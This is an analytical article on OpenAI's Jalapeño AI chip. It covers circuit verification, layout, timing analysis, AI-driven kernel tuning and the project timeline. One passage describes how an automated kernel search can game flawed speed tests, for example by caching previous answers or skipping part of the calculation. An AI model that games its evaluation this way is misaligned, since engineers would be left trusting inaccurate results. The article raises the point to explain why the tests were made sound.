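An engineer can be sure that a new circuit gives the right answers without knowing why it is smaller. The team needs a precise definition of "the same answers", a way to check that the circuit meets it without relying on the model's explanation, and a measurement of the circuit's area and speed.

The definition needs care with floating-point numbers, because rounding makes the order of additions matter. BF16 keeps eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a circuit rounds to BF16 after every step, 256 + 1 comes to 256, and adding another 1 still leaves 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. A model that reorders the additions in a reduction circuit could make the circuit smaller but also change its results. That might be harmless in a language model, which tolerates small errors,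 but the engineers should decide knowingly whether to accept it.

The circuits that the chip repeats most are also the easiest to check. BF16 has 65,536 possible bit patterns, so a BF16 multiplier has about 4.3 billion possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests per second, a computer could try all of them in under five seconds. A four-bit multiplier has only 256 pairs. If every answer matches the original circuit's, the new circuit is as correct as the original, even if nobody understands how it works.

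Testing every input becomes infeasible as circuits take in more numbers. A dot product of 32 pairs of four-bit numbers has 2^256 possible inputs, so the team must either formally prove that the old and new circuits agree or test only a sample. If the new circuit fails on one rare combination of inputs, an engineer who does not understand the design has little idea where to look for that combination.

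A multiplier that takes one clock cycle instead of two delivers its results early, so the engineers have to adjust the neighbouring circuits and then check the larger block that contains them.

An unexplained circuit is also harder to change later. If the next chip uses a different number format, engineers may not know which parts of the old multiplier to keep. The team can guard against this by keeping the readable original, both to check replacements and as a starting point for new designs. It can then discard the optimized version and have a model produce a new one for the next chip, much as programmers recompile their code for a new processor without studying the machine instructions.

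Synthesis software already selects millions of cells for a modern chip, and nobody reads through them all. Engineers trust the result because separate tools check it.

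## Layout, verification and sign-off

Broadcom did most of the design work that remained after synthesis turned Jalapeño's code into a netlist, which lists every gate in a circuit and every connection between gates. Broadcom used its own workflow to place the gates and wire them together, and OpenAI's physical-design engineers advised on the layout. Infobae reports that OpenAI designed the whole system, including the inference accelerator, its memory hierarchy and the network that connects the parts, while Broadcom mainly handled physical design and manufacturing.

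TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* notes that Meta, Amazon and Google have also turned to firms like Broadcom and Marvell for help with their own AI chips, as these firms offer design services and intellectual property that can be hard to replicate in-house.

Few teams would want to design Jalapeño's external links from scratch. Shan and colleagues describe a separate piece of silicon with 32 lanes, which together send 800 gigabytes per second to other chips, or 200 billion bits per second in each lane. A circuit this fast depends on the exact shape of its transistors and wires, so engineers cannot generate it from Verilog as they would a multiplier. Broadcom also makes the network switches at the other end of these links.

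Although OpenAI and Broadcom divided the work at the netlist, they still had to coordinate. If the layout put two blocks too far apart for a signal to cross between them in one tick, Broadcom could move the blocks or use faster wires. OpenAI could instead add a register halfway and let the signal take two ticks, but only someone who knows the architecture can say whether the extra tick does any harm.

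### Why AI did less of the layout

The back end still depended heavily on Broadcom and on human engineers, according to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* (2026). One reason was that Broadcom had only OpenAI's public models, while OpenAI's own engineers could use stronger internal ones.

Layout work also suits language models less well. Software already places the cells and routes the wires, so the engineer's job is largely to set targets, arrange the big blocks and work out why a run failed. A layout is a huge geometric object, and each manufacturing process has confidential rules for drawing one, so a model's training data will include little of either.

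Layout runs are slow, too. If the software takes 20 hours and the engineer's work takes two, a model that did that work instantly would shorten each iteration by just 9%.

Running many attempts at once can make up for slow tools. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Ho as saying at a Synopsys event that his team starts "hundreds" of AI agents to work overnight on verification, area and timing closure (adjusting a circuit until every signal arrives on time). The agents read the tools' logs, try to diagnose the problem, change the settings and run the tools again. If a run takes all night, 200 agents can produce 200 results by morning instead of one. This saves time when the attempts are independent, but not when each change depends on the result of the last.

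Ho seems to describe more back-end automation than Xataka reports. Both accounts can be true if the agents mostly worked on OpenAI's own blocks, because OpenAI needed timing and area estimates for those blocks before Broadcom could lay out the whole chip. Ho was also explaining how his team uses agents in general, so some of what he said may not apply to Jalapeño's first version.

### Checking what the circuit does

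Simulation begins long before layout. Engineers feed the same inputs to the RTL and to a reference model, a simpler program they write from the specification, and compare the outputs.

Coverage, the record of what the tests have exercised, matters because some faults appear only in rare coincidences. Suppose a queue between a core and its memory holds up to eight requests, and a design mistake makes it lose one whenever the queue is full and a new request arrives on the same clock tick that an old one leaves. If ordinary work produces this coincidence once in 10 billion ticks, a chip running at 1.70 GHz loses a request about every six seconds. A simulation of a large chip might run at only 1,000 ticks per second, and would need about 116 days to simulate that many ticks. Engineers therefore write tests that deliberately keep the queue full, and check the coverage record to see whether the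 coincidence occurred.

Simulation catches wrong answers, lost requests and blocks that wait for each other forever, but not mistakes in the specification. It also misses a misreading of the specification if the circuit and the reference model share it. This is a danger when one AI model writes both the circuit and the tests, because it may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice. Having an engineer write the reference model reduces the risk.

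After synthesis, the team has to know that the gates still do what the RTL describes. Simulating everything again at the level of gates would be very slow and would still cover only some inputs. Engineers use equivalence checking instead, which produces a mathematical proof. The software pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, then searches for any inputs that would make the two store different values. Here is a circuit that chooses between `a` and `b`, with one correct and one faulty version in gates:

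```
RTL:            if s { a } else { b }
Correct gates:  (s AND a) OR ((NOT s) AND b)
Faulty gates:   (s AND a) OR (s AND b)
```

The faulty version lacks the NOT. When `s` and `a` are 0 and `b` is 1, the RTL outputs 1 and the faulty gates output 0. An equivalence checker would find these or other values that expose the difference, and the engineer could use them to locate the fault. If the checker proves that no such values exist, the two versions agree on every input. Each comparison covers only the logic between one set of registers and the next, so the checker can work through a chip with many millions of gates in small pieces.

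Equivalence checking catches faults introduced after the RTL is finished, for example when an engineer edits the netlist by hand late in the schedule. It does not catch errors in the RTL itself, because the gates reproduce them. The check is harder when a new version of a design moves or removes registers. One of the multipliers that OpenAI's models redesigned takes one clock cycle instead of two, so some of the old registers have no counterpart in the new circuit, and a tool has to compare the two designs over several cycles.

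### Checking the layout

A circuit with the right logic can still fail if its signals arrive at the wrong time. Static timing analysis works out how much time each path has to spare, which engineers call slack:

slack = clock period − (register delay + gate delay + wire delay + setup time)

Register delay is the time a register takes to put out its new value, and setup time is how long a value must hold steady before the next register can store it. At 1.70 GHz the clock period is 588 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). With illustrative delays, a path might look like this:

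588 − (40 + 410 + 90 + 30) = 18 picoseconds

The path is fast enough, with 18 picoseconds to spare. If someone moves a cell and the longer wire adds 30 picoseconds of delay, the signal arrives 12 picoseconds late. The team would then have to shorten the path or slow the whole chip to 1.67 GHz, because every register shares the clock.

The analysis is called static because it does not simulate any data, so it can cover every path, which no set of test inputs could do. Engineers repeat it for different temperatures and supply voltages. OpenAI's engineers plan to raise Jalapeño's clock to 1.80 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware. That would cut the clock period to 556 picoseconds, and the analysis would then show the example path to be 14 picoseconds too slow. A higher supply voltage could make up the difference, but the chip would use more power.

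Signals can also arrive too early. If two registers sit close together with almost no logic between them, and the clock reaches the second one slightly late, the first register's new value may arrive before the second has stored the old one. Engineers call this a hold violation. Slowing the clock does not help, because both registers are responding to the same tick. A serious hold violation may therefore make a chip useless at any speed, whereas a chip with a late signal may still sell as a slower model.

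Signal-integrity analysis deals with wires that disturb each other. Two long wires side by side behave like a weak capacitor, so a voltage change on one affects the voltage on the other. If both switch in opposite directions at once, each slows the other down. An extra delay of 25 picoseconds would turn the example path's 18 picoseconds of slack into a shortfall of 7. If the second wire is supposed to hold a steady voltage, a large enough disturbance can create a brief false signal, which a register may store as a real one. The usual fixes are to move the wires apart or put a grounded wire between them. Either can lengthen another path, so engineers then have to repeat the timing analysis.

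### Why 99.99% is not enough

Ho told Tom's Hardware that, besides lacking an alternative, the team used standard tools for these final checks because "we" wanted to be sure the results were "good and correct". His "we" presumably includes Broadcom, since timing and signal-integrity analysis work on the layout that Broadcom produced. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for this software, according to SemiAnalysis. Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens, bought Ho's first company, 0-In, according to Optica.

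Ho has used round numbers to explain why a chip team cannot simply trust a model's output. If a chip has 100 million gates and a model gets 99.99% of them right, the number of wrong gates is:

100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000

One wrong gate in a bad place can ruin a chip. The model would have to get 99.999999% of gates right to average one wrong gate per chip. Even then, if mistakes are independent, each chip would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. For a 99% chance of a chip with no mistakes, the error rate would have to be about one in 10 billion gates.

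Mistakes cluster in groups of gates because a model writes lines of code, not individual gates. One bad line in a circuit that the chip repeats thousands of times produces thousands of bad gates, and fixing that line corrects them all. The 10,000 wrong gates might therefore come from a handful of errors, which would be much easier to repair than 10,000 separate ones. They would still make the chip unusable if nobody found them before tape-out.

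Jalapeño's built-in redundancy does not help with design errors either. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI can still use a chip in which some cores or memory channels are defective. That protects against manufacturing defects, which fall in different places on different chips, but a design error is in every copy of a core, so there is no good copy to switch to.

Ho's argument is strongest against using a model as the final judge of whether a design works. It is much weaker against letting a model propose designs that a reliable tool then checks. Suppose a model gets a small block right only 90% of the time, and an equivalence checker rejects every wrong version. The team needs an average of 1.11 attempts per block, and every accepted block matches the original. If the model also did the checking and missed one in ten wrong versions, about 1.1% of the accepted blocks would be wrong, or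 about 11 in a design with 1,000 such blocks.

Simulation is somewhere in between. It can't prove that a design is correct, so people have to decide when they have tested enough. A model can help by writing more tests and tracing failures. A false alarm from the model wastes a few hours of an engineer's time, which is less serious than a false assurance that a block has been thoroughly tested, because that can let a fault into the manufactured chip.

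OpenAI's claim that AI shortened Jalapeño's verification loops is about speed. Neither that claim nor the company's November tests on two small processors shows how well models find faults. In the tests, a design scored zero if it did not work and 1.0 if it matched the best result under the test's constraints, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the AMD work. An average of 0.5 could mean that every design worked but fell well short of the best, or that half matched the best and half did not work, which is a very different result for a verification team. The models also designed processors that other software checked, whereas a verification engineer has to find the mistakes in someone else's design.

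### From A0 to B0

Shan and colleagues put B0's performance per watt roughly 25% above A0's. B0 was still being manufactured at the time, so the figure was probably predicted from simulations and from measurements of A0.

A 25% gain in performance per watt means the same work takes 80% of the power (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8), so a workload that draws 550 watts on A0 would draw 440 on B0. Tom's Hardware suspected oversights in A0 because the gain was closer to that of a new generation of chips and the hardware team was new.

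That is plausible, and such oversights could easily have passed every check described above. Jalapeño is supposed to switch off blocks that a given phase of inference does not need. A block that stayed on unnecessarily would waste power, but its results would still be correct and its signals would arrive on time. Engineers estimate power before tape-out, but they have to assume how often each part of the chip will be active, and real workloads can differ from those assumptions.

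Caution could also explain much of the gain. A team that has never built a chip before has good reason to leave generous safety margins, and one common margin is a higher supply voltage than the circuits strictly need. The power a circuit uses for switching rises with the square of the voltage:

switching power ∝ voltage² × clock frequency

Lowering the voltage by 11% at the same clock speed cuts switching power by about 21%, because switching power scales with the square of the voltage (0.89² ≈ 0.79). That alone would account for a gain of roughly 25%. But lower voltage makes transistors slower, so the team would first have to find and speed up the paths with the least slack. Measurements of A0 would have shown which paths those were.

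The team also had six months after tape-out to improve the design before it saw any chips, and OpenAI's models were getting better throughout. Design improvements that came too late for A0 could have gone straight into B0. The dates fit this explanation well. A0 chips arrived in May and B0 was in the factory by 25 August, leaving little more than three months to test A0, change the design, repeat the layout and run the checks again. By common convention, a new letter in a stepping's name means the transistors have changed as well as the wiring, and a new number means only the wiring has. If OpenAI follows that convention, B0 is a substantial revision, and the team probably began it before A0 came back.

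The A0 chip worked and reached its target frequency and power, whatever faults it had. Shan and colleagues also confirmed that models running on it scored about as well on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, as they did on Nvidia chips. A serious arithmetic fault would probably have lowered those scores, but a rare one might not have, because a language model can still give the right answer after a small error in one of its billions of calculations.

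All this makes a major logic error in A0 unlikely, but it does not rule out oversights that wasted power. OpenAI has not published a list of the changes and the power each one saves, so it is unclear how much of the 25% came from correcting mistakes.

Shan and colleagues identify one weakness in A0. Its tracing, which records what the chip does while it runs, was limited, and B0's is much better. They think the team probably used its experience of running A0 to improve the tracing. Better tracing shows engineers and AI models where a program is losing time, though it does not make a chip faster by itself.

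## Programming the finished chip with AI

The Jalapeño chips that reached OpenAI in May 2026 could do nothing useful without kernels. A kernel specifies which numbers to fetch from memory, which part of the chip works on them and where the results go. A language model repeats a few dozen kinds of operation in layer after layer, and each kind needs a kernel. One bad kernel can slow the whole model. If an operation should take 5% of the model's running time but its kernel is 20 times too slow, that operation takes as long as the entire model should have, and the model runs at about half speed.

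OpenAI could not reuse kernels written for other chips, because a fast kernel depends on the number of cores, the size of their memories and the connections between them. The team wrote its software from scratch, according to Shan and colleagues.

Writing a kernel that gives the right answer is usually quicker than making it fast. To make it fast, an engineer has to decide how to split the tables of numbers, where to put the pieces, in what order to process them and how early to fetch each one. With ten options for each choice, testing all 10,000 combinations at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. Engineers can rule out most combinations from experience, but the work is still slow. According to SemiAnalysis, engineers spent thousands of hours tuning the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 for existing chips.

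A compiler can make some of these choices automatically. But *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) points out that the part of a compiler that targets a particular chip is expensive to build and maintain, and investigates whether language models could do that part's job instead. OpenAI takes a similar approach with Jalapeño. It writes the chip's kernels in code close to the hardware's own instructions, up to about 3,000 lines for a single kernel, and leaves much of the tuning to Codex. Shan and colleagues think that if Jalapeño succeeds, the industry's long pursuit of a perfect universal compiler will look misguided.

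### Memory beside each core

OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño as a clear, predictable target for both human and AI programmers. Each of the 64 core slices has a fast path to its own share of the memory. If the shares are equal, each holds about 3.4 GiB and delivers about 240 gigabytes per second. A core can reach the other shares only over a general network that OpenAI deliberately kept weak, according to Tom's Hardware. A kernel that keeps all its data in one share therefore gets only a sixty-fourth of the chip's memory bandwidth.

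Cores exchange results through a separate collective network. For example, a kernel can divide a large table of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) among all 64 slices. Each core multiplies its own piece by the inputs, and the collective network adds up the partial results. The programmer writes this exchange into the kernel explicitly. On a chip where any core can read any address, the programmer can leave such exchanges to the hardware. That is convenient, but when cores end up waiting for one another, the cause is hard to find.

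The cores still have to synchronize, meaning they wait until the sum is complete. Because the collective network does little else, the wait should take about the same time on every run. It also needs to be short. At its fastest setting in OpenAI's August tests, Jalapeño produced a token of DeepSeek R1's output every 1.43 milliseconds. That model has 61 layers, which leaves about 23 microseconds for each, so one extra microsecond of waiting per layer would add about 4% to the time per token. To avoid similar delays between operations, OpenAI runs the whole inference loop as one very large kernel, nicknamed "gigakernel", so the server's ordinary processor doesn't have to start each operation separately.

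Tom's Hardware considers this architecture harder to program because the software has to track where everything is. That is true for a person programming by hand, but it may help an automated search, because the decisions that affect speed appear in the code, where a model can change them and measure the effect.

### Gluon

Engineers program Jalapeño in Gluon, a kernel language that OpenAI built on its earlier language Triton. In Triton, the programmer describes what to do with a block of numbers, and the compiler decides how to spread the work over the hardware. Gluon leaves more of those decisions to the programmer. On Jalapeño, each Gluon program stays on one core and works through the pieces of the work the programmer assigns to it.

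Gluon's most distinctive feature is the layout, a rule that says which part of the hardware holds which element of a table. Here are two possible layouts for a table with 128 rows, numbered from 0 to 127:

```
Layout A:  core = row ÷ 2, rounded down
Layout B:  core = remainder of row ÷ 64
```

Layout A puts row 70 on core 35, and layout B puts it on core 6. If one kernel writes its results in layout A and the next reads its input in layout B, all but two rows have to move to another core. A good programmer avoids such moves or overlaps them with other work.

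OpenAI expresses layouts in a form of algebra called Linear Layouts, which works on the binary digits of these positions. Row 70, for example, is 1000110 in binary. Layout A takes the first six digits as the core number (100011, or 35), and layout B takes the last six (000110, or 6). Because the rules are this simple, software can work out the conversion between two layouts and prove it correct. A model's rearrangement of a table can still be slow, but it is less likely to lose a row.

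### Caches and prefetching

Inside each core, Jalapeño is harder to predict. Most AI chips give a core a scratchpad, a small fast memory that the program fills and empties by explicit commands. Jalapeño's cores have a cache instead, and the hardware decides what stays in it. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI chose this arrangement to avoid fixed delays that are hard to hide when each core has only a little work to do. The price is that a kernel's speed depends on good prefetching, which means requesting data before the core needs it:

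```
Without prefetching:        With prefetching:

for each block:             request the first block
    request this block      for each block:
    wait for it                 request the next block
    multiply                    wait for this block
                                multiply
```

If the memory can deliver one block every 100 nanoseconds and each multiplication takes 60, each block takes 160 nanoseconds without prefetching. Prefetching loads the next block while the core multiplies the current one, which cuts the time per block to 100 nanoseconds. The kernel then does the same arithmetic 1.6 times faster.

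Prefetches are hard to time. The core has to wait if the request goes out too late, but if it goes out too early, the new block may push out data the core still needs or be pushed out itself before the core gets to it. A programmer can work out on paper where each block is in a scratchpad at any moment, whereas the contents of a cache depend on all the data that has recently passed through it. Shan and colleagues call prefetching less predictable and "more difficult to reason about", and TechInsights describes software-managed transfers as more deterministic.

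This weakens OpenAI's description of the chip as predictable, though mainly for work inside a core. This is less of a problem for a model that can try many prefetching patterns and time each one than for an engineer who wants to know the best one in advance. Both groups of analysts think OpenAI relies on Codex for this search.

### What the roofline means for a kernel

An engineer or a model also needs to know when to stop tuning, and the roofline shows them. On Jalapeño, the limits set by arithmetic and memory meet at about 870 operations per byte. Below that ratio, memory limits a kernel's speed, and the kernel can raise that limit only by fetching less data or doing more with each byte. Above it, the arithmetic circuits are the limit, and the kernel has to keep them busy.

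Either memory bandwidth or compute can limit the same multiplication. A four-bit weight takes up half a byte. To produce one token for one user, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or four operations per byte. At 15.4 terabytes per second, that limits the chip to 4 × 15.4 = 61.6 teraflops, or 0.46% of its peak. Nobody could make a kernel running at that speed faster without changing the calculation.

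If the chip serves 100 users at once with the same weights, it performs 400 operations for each byte of weights and can reach 46% of its peak. At about 218 users, it performs about 870 operations per byte and can in principle reach its full peak. Reading a long prompt also applies the same weights to thousands of tokens at once, so it usually involves well over 870 operations per byte.

The ratio changes with the number format. Jalapeño's peak for eight-bit arithmetic is 3.4 petaflops, so the limits in that format meet at about 220 operations per byte.

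### How the models tune a kernel

OpenAI starts with a kernel that gives correct answers, even if it is slow. An internal AI system then optimizes it for speed, according to ServeTheHome. AMD has used a similar method on its own chips. *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel* describes how AMD's agents translate a reference version from PyTorch, a common framework for writing AI models, into Triton and then optimize it with the roofline as a guide.

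Each round begins with a proposed change, such as cutting a table into larger blocks or requesting data earlier. The new version must give the same answers as the reference, apart from small rounding differences. OpenAI also runs its kernels through a sanitizer it built. Sanitizers look for faults such as reading outside the permitted memory, which may corrupt the answer in some runs but not others.

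If a version passes, the system measures its speed on the chip or on chilisim, OpenAI's simulator. The model then receives the results, keeps what helped and proposes another change. The simulator let the team test ideas before any chips existed. It is accurate to within 5%, which is enough to reject a version that is twice as slow, but it cannot reliably rank two versions that differ by 3%, so the last few per cent of improvement have to be measured on the real chip.

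Such a search can go wrong if the measurement is flawed, because the model works towards whatever score it gets. When Databricks, a data and AI company, built its own system for this work, it expected the search to be the hard part, but first had to make sure its tests measured what it intended. If a speed test always uses the same input, for example, a kernel could store the answer from the previous run and return it almost instantly. If a test allows too much rounding error, the fastest version may be one that skips part of the calculation. Checking a finished kernel inside a complete model catches many such faults. OpenAI did this on the chip for its fastest kernels.

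### From 0.31% to 88.94%

OpenAI's models raised the speed of one attention kernel from 0.31% to 88.94% of the theoretical limit in about 40 hours, according to company figures that Infobae reports. Language models use attention to draw on earlier parts of a text. If the limit is the kernel's roofline, as seems likely, the final version was about 287 times faster than the first.

Most of that factor comes from the low starting point. Nobody tries to make the first version fast. A kernel that used only one of the 64 core slices, and ran that slice at a fifth of its possible speed, would reach 1/64 × 1/5 = 0.31% of the chip's limit. OpenAI has not described its first version, but a competent engineer would quickly correct faults like these. The same final speed looks quite different from other starting points:

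| Starting speed, as a share of the limit | Speed-up on reaching 88.94% |
|---|---|
| 0.31% | 287 times |
| 10% | 8.9 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |

The final figure, 88.94%, is the more impressive one, because further tuning could make the kernel at most about 12% faster without changing the calculation. In 40 hours, a normal working week, one engineer could probably fix a slow kernel's worst problems but would find the remaining gains much harder. This comparison is rough because OpenAI has not said how many agents worked in parallel or how much computing power they used. If each attempt took five minutes, one agent could make 480 attempts in 40 hours, and 100 agents could make 48,000.

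The kernel was probably for DeepSeek R1, since OpenAI had no kernel for that model's unusual form of attention until it began testing the model. Attention normally stores a separate set of numbers for each of its "heads", which track different relationships in the text. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses these into one shared set. In the original form of attention, each 16-bit number the chip fetches is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. In DeepSeek R1, all 128 heads use every stored number, and each head uses most of them twice, for a total of roughly 240 operations per byte. OpenAI could not simply adapt an existing kernel, because a kernel for the original form mainly has to keep the memory busy, while an MLA kernel has to keep the arithmetic circuits busy too.

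When OpenAI announced Jalapeño in June, Ho predicted that it would run the company's most important workloads "close to the hardware's theoretical limits". One kernel at 88.94% is consistent with that, but a whole workload can be less efficient because it also includes slower kernels and time spent waiting for other chips.

Engineers can estimate the maximum speed of a whole model by dividing memory bandwidth by the data each token requires. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of a server with 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a model that needs about 21 gigabytes per token. That server could produce at most about 3,047 tokens per second for one user. OpenAI estimated the corresponding limit for 128 Jalapeño chips at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second and acknowledged that the real system runs well below it.

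### Faster than the experts' kernels

OpenAI also compared AI-written kernels with a much stronger baseline, kernels its own expert engineers had already written. On GPT-OSS, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster. They covered attention and the mixture-of-experts blocks, which send each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks.

No kernel can run faster than its roofline limit, so if the AI version was 1.8 times as fast as the experts' version, the experts had reached at most 56% of that limit, or at most 67% if it was 1.5 times as fast. This assumes that both versions fetched the same data. A model could also have combined two operations so that the result of the first didn't have to travel to memory and back, which would raise the limit.

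The experts had been working with real chips for three months at most, and OpenAI has not said how long they spent on these kernels. With more time they might have closed some of the gap. Nor does the result apply to every part of GPT-OSS. OpenAI specifies that it covers selected blocks and not the full model, and it has not published results for blocks where AI did no better than people. The effect on the whole model depends on how much of the running time the selected blocks take up:

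new running time = share of other work + share of these blocks ÷ speed-up

If the blocks account for 60% of the running time and become 1.8 times faster, the model's running time falls to 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 1.8 = 0.73 of what it was, so the model runs about 1.36 times faster. If the blocks become 1.5 times faster, the model runs 1.25 times faster.

Gains of this size are plausible, because others have reported larger ones. Databricks used AI to generate kernels for the model Qwen 3.5 122B that were 1.8 to 5.2 times faster than the best available in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Databricks did this on GPUs, the general-purpose chips that run most AI models, so its result also raises doubts about how much of OpenAI's gain comes from Jalapeño's design. If AI can tune kernels this well on GPUs, local memory and explicit communication may be helpful but not essential.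 OpenAI has not published a fair comparison, in which the same models would write the same kernel for both kinds of chip.

### Three models in two months

OpenAI says that Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, helped it bring three open-weight models to high performance on Jalapeño within two months, though none had been in the chip's original production plan. The three models in its August tests were GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Getting whole models to run well is broader evidence than the result for any single kernel, because a model runs only when all its kernels work together. However, some of the work on DeepSeek R1 would have carried over to Kimi K2.5, because both use MLA.

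A new model requires new code and decisions about how to divide the model among chips. One common method, tensor parallelism, gives each chip some of the attention heads. That is awkward with MLA, because all the heads need the same stored numbers. According to Doubleword's *Throughputmaxxing*, a simple version of the method has to copy those numbers to every chip, so a model spread over 32 chips would hold 32 copies. An alternative is to repeat the attention layers on each chip and have each chip handle different users' requests.

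Shan and colleagues saw the software improve quickly during their tests. In eight days, the team went from splitting a model over eight chips to 32, and in less than two weeks, throughput more than doubled at some response speeds. Such rapid gains are a good sign for the method but also show how unfinished the software was. The tests used single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Shan and colleagues had seen no results for long conversations with agents, which put more strain on the software that stores earlier text and distributes requests. TechInsights still considers the software's immaturity a weak point.

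OpenAI acknowledges that each new family of models needs new kernels. Tom's Hardware adds that the best placement of data may change whenever OpenAI changes the number of cores, the memory or the networks in a later chip. If kernels took thousands of engineering hours each time, OpenAI would have a strong reason to keep the hardware stable. Tuning them with AI takes less of engineers' time, which gives the company more freedom to change the hardware. Infobae reports that OpenAI also expects fast kernel work to shorten the period between first silicon and wider production, because engineers can find and correct performance problems sooner.

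### How much people took part

According to Shan and colleagues, people were closely involved in the early kernel work, but less so after OpenAI moved to a larger internal version of Codex. Ho said that when kernel optimization began in May, the team was "shocked" at how much Codex had improved since tape-out. Shan and colleagues write that by the time of the DeepSeek tests, Codex could produce fast, working kernels without any of OpenAI's kernel engineers intervening.

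Ho, on the other hand, repeatedly stressed the importance of talented engineers guiding the AI, Tom's Hardware reports. Both accounts can be true, because Codex could work alone on a kernel only after the team had a language to write it in, a reference to compare it with, a sanitizer and a way to measure its speed. Somebody also had to choose which kernels were worth the effort and how much rounding error to accept. The 40 hours cover only the search, and OpenAI has not published how many hours its engineers spent on this other work.

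## How much of the nine-month schedule was due to AI

OpenAI's models wrote their fastest kernels at least six months after Jalapeño's design went to the factory, so that work cannot explain the nine months that OpenAI says it took to reach tape-out. When OpenAI unveiled the chip in June 2026, it said it believed the nine-month development cycle was the fastest ever for an advanced, high-performance ASIC. It credited the close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's skill at turning designs into silicon, and its own models, which it said had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process".

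Estimating the models' share of the time saved requires knowing how much time the project saved in total. This is hard to determine because the reported durations are measured between different events.

### The timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Ho joins OpenAI | LinkedIn |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team and designing | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
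| February 2025 | First RTL | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Tom's Hardware |
| May 2026 | First chips arrive | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom unveil the chip | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results, with B0 already in the factory | Shan and colleagues |

The nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out. Shan and colleagues report 16 months to the same tape-out, counted from the first hiring. Infobae reports under 20 months from the initial architecture to the first chip. Twenty months before May 2026 is September 2024, so Infobae's figure is consistent with a concept in late 2024. Tom's Hardware reports "less than two years" from concept to reveal, which is also consistent with that date.

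Lorica told Ho that he had heard figures of 16, 19 and nine months for the time to tape-out. The 19-month figure probably covers the time to the first chips in May 2026, which would put the start in October 2024. Counting back 19 months from tape-out gives April 2024, which is probably too early because OpenAI began hiring the team in the middle of that year.

Tape-out came two years after Ho arrived. Counting from his arrival is unfair to OpenAI, which was not openly building a chip in 2023, but Ho had presumably started thinking about architecture before the first engineer joined him.

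### Dates that do not fit

Ho told Tom's Hardware that the work started in November 2025, which cannot be right. The chip taped out that month, and he said the models improved enormously between the start of the work and tape-out. Brockman was also already describing the models' work on the chip in October 2025, as Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas* reported. The simplest explanation is that Ho meant November 2024, or that the year was transcribed incorrectly. November 2024 would match the date of the architecture concept and leave a full year for the models to improve.

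In a summary line of its June announcement, OpenAI said the chip went "from design to production in nine months". In the text below, it described the period as "initial design to manufacturing tape-out", which is a smaller claim. The company was still qualifying the chip for production in August, and Shan and colleagues expect output to rise gradually over 2027, with most of it late in the year. The phrase "initial design" is also loose, because the architecture concept was already two to four months old when the nine months began.

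ServeTheHome lists Codex as running on the chip in early 2026, before any chips had come back from the factory. Tom's Hardware says the chips came back and ran Codex in May. ServeTheHome reported live from the talk, so it may have misread a timeline slide. OpenAI could also have been running Codex on its simulator by then, though a whole language model would run very slowly that way.

A second nine-month figure causes some confusion. Shan and colleagues describe the August test results as coming "just 9 months into the program", but they are counting from the November tape-out. By their own dates, the programme was then about 25 months old.

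### What the old baseline measures

Ho did not say when his "old baseline" of 18 months to two years starts. He said that teams on the old schedule often had existing designs to work from, while OpenAI had "not a line of code" to refer to.

Futurum Group uses almost the same range, 18 to 24 months, and defines it. It is the time from concept to tape-out for a leading accelerator, and Futurum considers it fast. On that definition the number to compare is not nine months. Jalapeño went from concept to tape-out in 11 to 13 months, depending on what "late 2024" means. The choice of starting point makes a large difference to the apparent saving:

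| Jalapeño's starting point | Months to tape-out | Saving against 18 months | Saving against 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL | 9 | 50% | 63% |
| Architecture concept | About 12 | 33% | 50% |
| First hiring | About 16 | 11% | 33% |

Tom's Hardware writes that OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half. That is true if the typical timeline is measured from the first RTL, or if it is measured from the concept and an ordinary chip takes the full 24 months. If Ho and Futurum are using the same baseline, OpenAI saved between six and 12 months. This large saving is the total from AI and all other factors combined.

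The end point also matters, and the comparison may be slightly unfair to OpenAI on this count. According to Shan and colleagues, the November tape-out covered the chip's CoWoS design as well as the compute die. CoWoS is TSMC's method of mounting a compute die and its memory side by side on a shared base. A company that counted only the time until its main die was ready could report a shorter schedule for the same work.

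Google built its first TPU before language models could write code. Its engineers reported in 2017 that they had designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in its data centres in 15 months. Jalapeño will have taken at least 24 months from concept to deployment, or about 30 from the first hiring, if OpenAI meets its target of deploying the chip by the end of 2026. This doesn't show that OpenAI was slow, because the first TPU was much simpler. It used an older 28-nanometre process, ran at 700 MHz and had ordinary memory. But a good team with modest hardware ambitions could design an AI chip very quickly without any help from AI.

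Shan and colleagues instead compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's Rubin. Rubin's CoWoS design taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño's, yet by August they had seen better results from Jalapeño. They call OpenAI's timeline "shockingly quick". Nvidia was ahead in shipping, though, with Rubin systems starting to go out to customers while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Because the comparison starts at tape-out, it is evidence about testing and software, where Codex clearly helped, but not about how long the design took.

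### How much faster the front end had to be

Language models did less for the layout than for the logic, which limits how much of the saving they can explain. Suppose an ordinary chip takes 18 months, of which six are back-end work that AI does not shorten. To finish in nine months, the team has to fit everything else into three:

speed-up needed = 12 ÷ (9 − 6) = 4

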